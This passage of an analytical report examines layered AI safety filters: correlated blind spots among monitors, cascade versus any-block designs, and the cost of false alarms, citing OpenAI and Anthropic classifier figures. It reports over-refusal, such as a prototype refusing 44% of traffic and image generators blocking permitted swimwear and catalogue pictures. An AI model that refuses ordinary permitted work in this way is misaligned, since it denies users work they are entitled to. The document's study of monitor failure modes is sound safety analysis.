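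Yang also could not determine why the judges missed the same actions. The judges may share a weakness, but the overlap could also arise simply because some actions are harder to judge than others, as the statisticians Eckhardt and Lee had shown for software. Yang estimated that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the method of measurement.

A layer can miss different outputs from the other layers and still be a poor filter. The rule layer missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set involving cloud services, which its rules were not designed to cover. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the layer's overall misses fell by 20%, but the pack caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A filter's own recall is therefore a poor guide to what it will add to a stack.

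OpenAI and Karne also treated false alarms differently. Karne held them fixed, and the apparent benefit of a second monitor disappeared. OpenAI does not report false alarms for either filter, so part of the drop from 87 misses to 27 may have occurred only because the two filters together flag more of everything. OpenAI could test this by lowering the output filter's threshold until it alone blocked as many harmless requests as both filters do together, then counting its misses. My guess is that the pair would still miss less, because a picture and a request contain different information, but the published counts are not enough to confirm this.

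Karne's result also does not show how well an output filter would catch the answers that these monitors let through. An answer to an indirect request may state the harmful content openly, and a filter that reads such an answer would not share the monitors' difficulty with indirect wording. But output filters for text tend to have lower recall than prompt filters, and many are language models much like the guards Karne tested.

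### Counting joint misses in live traffic

All of these figures come from constructed test sets. In live traffic, harmful outputs that both filters miss are even harder to find than those that one filter misses. If ten harmful outputs in a million get past both filters, a random sample of 100,000 passed outputs will contain about one of them.

A company could estimate how many harmful outputs its filters miss by comparing what two of them catch, but the estimate is reliable only if the filters miss outputs independently. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If each filter catches 900 harmful outputs and 810 are the same, the estimated total is 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000, which implies 90% recall for each filter without anyone reviewing the outputs that both passed.

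The shortcut assumes that the filters' misses are independent, which is in doubt. In the example with 900 easy outputs and 100 hard ones, both filters would catch the same 868 outputs. The company would then estimate a total of 933 harmful outputs and a recall of 96% for each filter, when the true total is 1,000 and the true recall is 90%. The estimated recall of both filters rises as their misses overlap more.

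Shared misses are also hardest to measure when the filters are good. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that the correlation between two layers' failures is undefined if either layer never fails in the test, and uninformative if either almost never does.

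## The costs of adding filters

The case for layers also assumes that a service and its users can bear the false alarms, delay and computing that each new filter adds. How much it adds depends heavily on how the operator connects the filters.

A system with several filters can let any one of them block an output. OpenAI's image generators work this way, so generation stops if a check on the prompt, an uploaded picture or the finished image finds a violation. The alternative is a cascade, in which a filter that uses little compute checks everything and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate filter, which uses more compute and makes the decision. Outputs that the first filter doesn't flag go straight to the user, so the second filter can't catch what the first one missed.

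### Blocking by any filter and cascades

Suppose that two filters have recalls R₁ and R₂ and false-alarm rates F₁ and F₂, and that they make their mistakes independently.

| | Any filter can block | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) | R₁R₂ |
| False-alarm rate | 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) | F₁F₂ |

If two filters each have 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, blocking every output that either one flags raises recall to 99%. In the running example of a million outputs, misses fall from 100 to 10, but false alarms rise from 9,990 to about 19,900, and precision falls from 8% to about 5%. Seven such filters would flag 6.8% of harmless outputs, or almost 68,000.

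A cascade of the same two filters raises only about 100 false alarms, but its recall is 81%, lower than that of either filter alone. The operator can recover most of the loss by lowering the first filter's threshold. The first filter will then flag more harmless outputs, but these only go to the second filter for a further check. The last row of the next table assumes that the lower threshold gives the first filter 99% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate.

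| Arrangement | Harmful outputs missed | False alarms | Precision | Outputs the expensive filter checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 100 | 9,990 | 8% | none |
| Either filter can block | 10 | 19,880 | 5% | 989,110 |
| Cascade | 190 | 100 | 89% | 10,890 |
| Cascade with a lower first threshold | 109 | 999 | 47% | 100,890 |

A cascade uses an average of c₁ + e × c₂ compute per output, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute needed to run the first and second filters once, and e is the share of outputs that the first filter escalates. If the second filter uses 20 times as much compute as the first, the cascade in the last row uses about 15% as much as running the second filter on every output.

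Overlapping mistakes affect the two arrangements in opposite ways. In the earlier example of 900 easy and 100 hard outputs, the filters shared most of their misses, which undermined the case for letting either one block. In a cascade, the overlap raises recall because both filters catch the same 868 outputs, or 87%, compared with 81% if their misses were independent.

Shared false alarms lower the total when either filter can block a request, but raise it in a cascade, where both must flag the request. If the two filters shared half of their false alarms, the total would fall from 19,900 to about 15,000 in the first case and rise from 100 to about 5,000 in the second. Some overlap is likely in practice. Karne's best pair of monitors flagged 1.8% of ordinary requests between them, so they shared about a fifth of their false alarms.

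### What refusals cost in GPT-4o image generation

OpenAI published measures of both safety and over-refusal for GPT-4o image generation, which companies rarely do. The first, "not_unsafe", is the share of cases in which the system didn't produce a forbidden image. The second, "not_overrefuse", measures how often it didn't refuse a request that OpenAI's policies allow. An automated grader judged both.

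On the synthetic conversations that OpenAI generated from its policies, adding the chat model's refusals to the prompt and output filters raised not_unsafe from 0.969 to 0.975 but lowered not_overrefuse from 0.899 to 0.830. Forbidden images fell by about a fifth, while wrongful refusals rose by about two-thirds. The table shows the failures on all three test sets, with the filters alone and with the chat model's refusals added.

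| Test set | Forbidden image produced | Permitted request refused |
|---|---|---|
| Red teamers' conversations | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

The chat model can stop a request without an output filter, so its wrongful refusals add up in the same way as a filter's false alarms. Of the three kinds of content that OpenAI reported separately, the refusals had the largest effects, both good and bad, on violent, abusive or hateful images. On the red teamers' examples in this category, they cut forbidden images from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. OpenAI generally permits violence in fiction and art, so many permitted requests in this category resemble forbidden ones.

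On the real-world scenarios, the chat model's refusals reduce missed forbidden images and increase blocked permitted requests by the same amount, 0.3 percentage points. In everyday traffic, permitted requests greatly outnumber forbidden ones, so the refusals would block many more permitted requests than they would prevent forbidden images. If 1,000 of a million requests were forbidden, and each score covers only its own kind of request, the refusals would prevent about three forbidden images and block about 3,000 permitted requests. Both differences are small enough for rounding to matter, but rounding could not plausibly explain a thousandfold gap.

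OpenAI has since stopped publishing this comparison for its image generators. The system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give no over-refusal rate.

### Refusals and computing in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the best figures on the drawbacks of running filters in production. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses the list to generate training examples for the classifiers.

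*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype tuned to resist attacks refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations (about 19) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's accompanying post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the rise in refusals as not statistically significant.

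*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four filter designs. The computing column shows how much computing power each design uses relative to the older design, which is set at 100, not relative to Claude.

| Design | Live traffic refused | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate prompt and output filters | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads the request and response together | 0.038% | 150 |
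| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system: probe, then classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In the two-stage cascade, a small classifier ran on every exchange and escalated about 10% of them to a large classifier that cost about three times as much to run. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it ran on all the traffic. The cascade was responsible for only part of the drop in cost from 150 to 27.8, since a newer, more efficient version of the large classifier would have cut the cost to a third by itself.

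The cascade barely changed the refusal rate, which fell from 0.038% to 0.036%. If the two classifiers had raised false alarms independently, escalating only a tenth of the traffic would have cut refusals to about a tenth of their earlier level. The small classifier probably also flags the harmless exchanges that the large one refuses. This inference is rough because the classifiers had changed between the two tests.

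The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45.

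Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% is about 0.8%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. Compared with that version, the new system reduced refusals by about a third. They measured the 0.05% in a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The figure includes any queries the system was right to flag, so the false-alarm rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%.

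A rate that low would produce about 500 refusals in a million exchanges, a twentieth of the false alarms in the running example. It is known to be achievable only for a narrow subject that few people ask about. The paper also doesn't report the system's recall on ordinary traffic. The cascade's designers set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of their red-teaming examples, but no similar figure exists for harmful outputs in everyday use. If the small classifier missed many of those, the large one couldn't catch them.

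Anthropic could check for this by running the large classifier on a random sample of the exchanges that the small one didn't escalate, but that would measure only the small classifier's recall relative to the large one.

### Delay

When any one filter can block an output, the operator can run several at once, and the user waits only for the slowest. In a cascade, most users wait only for the first filter, which uses little compute, while those whose outputs it escalates wait for both.

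Reasoning filters are slow because each token of reasoning they write takes a separate pass through the model. In tests on a single graphics processor, Na found that a reasoning guard for images and text wrote about 238 tokens and took 10.12 seconds per verdict. ResponseGuard, which reads everything in one pass, took 67.6 milliseconds, plus a fixed 88 milliseconds if there was an image.

The difference matters most when users read answers as the model writes them. Checking a 20-sentence text answer after each sentence would take ResponseGuard about 1.4 seconds in total, spread over the time the model takes to write. The reasoning guard would take more than three minutes.

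Na reports that, for text alone, LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard with a similar F1 score. The reasoning seems to have contributed little in either the text guard or the guard that also handles images. When Na had these two guards regenerate their reasoning, the verdict changed on about 5% of inputs for the text guard, and on 2.5% of text and 7.8% of images for the other.

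OpenAI still considers reasoning worth the extra computing for some purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company can change the written policy of its internal reasoning filter faster than it could retrain a classifier. In some launches that year, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing, or up to about 19% on top of the computing used for everything else. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, because OpenAI's filter covers far more kinds of content.

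OpenAI uses a cascade, in which small classifiers select what the reasoning filter reviews. It also sometimes runs that filter asynchronously, so the user gets the output without waiting and the company intervenes later if the filter finds a problem. By then, the user may already have seen the harmful output.

A different kind of cascade could reduce this problem. Na suggests running a fast guard on every response and escalating the cases it is least sure about, including some it would otherwise have passed. ResponseGuard's error rate was 17.2% across all cases but 5.5% on the half it scored most confidently. Escalating the other half to a guard that takes ten seconds would still mean an average wait of about five seconds, although ordinary traffic probably contains fewer doubtful cases than a benchmark. The slower guard would also have to do better than the fast one on the escalated cases,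 and Na's reasoning guard was slightly worse overall on responses.

### Who bears the false alarms

False alarms fall mainly on people whose harmless requests resemble forbidden ones. Most people may never notice a filter that someone who sells swimwear runs into every day. If false alarms fell at random, someone who made 50 harmless pictures in a month would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block that month from one filter with a 1% false-alarm rate, and a 63% chance with two such filters.

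In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum about the image generator of that name, a long-time user in the lingerie and sleepwear business said the generator had begun to block neutral product pictures. A swimwear designer complained that it had also flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Another user, who makes fashion advertising, wrote that the tool had saved the cost of models, studios and reshoots, but that the blocks were forcing people back to them.

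Such complaints can't show how often false alarms happen, since people whose pictures went through had no reason to join the thread. Some of the blocks may not have been errors, if Google had decided to ban suggestive clothing, but they hurt the users' businesses just as much.

Developers who build products on a company's image generator also face these blocks. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer had asked for six pictures of a televised aerobics class with two hosts in leotards. The system returned an error stating that moderation had blocked the request as sexual at the output stage, but ChatGPT produced a picture from the same text.

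The generator makes a different picture each time, so that doesn't prove that OpenAI filters developers' requests more strictly. The developer also couldn't see the blocked pictures, so the filter may have been right. Asking for six pictures may have raised the risk too. If one flagged picture cancels the whole batch, a false-alarm rate of 1% per picture becomes 5.9% per request.

Women probably face more than their share of these errors, given the gaps that Leu and colleagues found on ordinary photos. Over-blocking can also drive customers to competitors. One participant in the Google thread recommended cancelling the subscription and switching to a rival generator with looser rules on swimsuits. If a competitor's filters are weaker, some of the harm that the original service's filters prevented may happen there instead.

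The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. ChatGPT now interrupts with a warning when a user appears to be looking for child abuse material. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI will also remove the conversation and suspend the user's access for 24 hours, with longer restrictions for repeated violations. A user flagged by mistake would therefore lose a day's access as well as the answer.

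### When one miss does grave harm

Ignoring the computing it requires, an extra filter is worth adding if it prevents more harm than its false alarms cause. In the running example, a second, independent filter that can also block outputs catches 90 more harmful outputs and adds 9,890 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if one miss does at least 110 times as much harm as one false alarm. If the filters share blind spots, as in the example of easy and hard outputs, the second filter catches only 32 more, and the required ratio rises to about 309.

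It is hard to argue that a mildly suggestive picture does 110 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a catalogue photo. Most people would accept far more false alarms for each harmful output blocked if that output were a sexual image of a real child or working instructions for a biological weapon. The severity of such content is the strongest reason to let any filter block outputs, and companies accept many false alarms on these subjects.

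In 2025 OpenAI didn't allow users to edit uploaded photos of children, and it tuned the classifier that enforced this rule to label doubtful cases as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children, with 80% precision. It therefore missed about 33 children and wrongly labelled about 270 other pictures as showing a child. It also failed to label 22% of the realistic pictures of adults as adults, so it would have stopped some adults from editing photos of themselves.

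OpenAI is similarly cautious about biology. Its tests found that Images 2.5 fell below the company's threshold for high biological risk, but it applied the stricter safeguards to every input and output anyway.

The most serious harms are also the rarest in everyday use. If one output in a million contained weapon instructions, an extra filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would block about 110,000 harmless outputs for each additional harmful one it caught. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would block about 5,500. Anthropic's researchers considered the prototype's 44% refusal rate impractical, even for blocking weapons content.

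Companies can also start with strict policies and relax them later. OpenAI writes that it often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts those policies as it learns about the risks. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written at the launch of GPT-4o image generation, the company's head of model behaviour described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm more precisely.

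A strict filter blocks fewer harmless requests when ordinary requests rarely come near the prohibited subject. Few conversations resemble a request for weapon instructions, so a strict filter for them inconveniences few people. A strict filter for sexual images produces more false alarms because it also has to classify beach photos and swimwear advertisements, and each added layer that can block an image on its own increases the number of false alarms.
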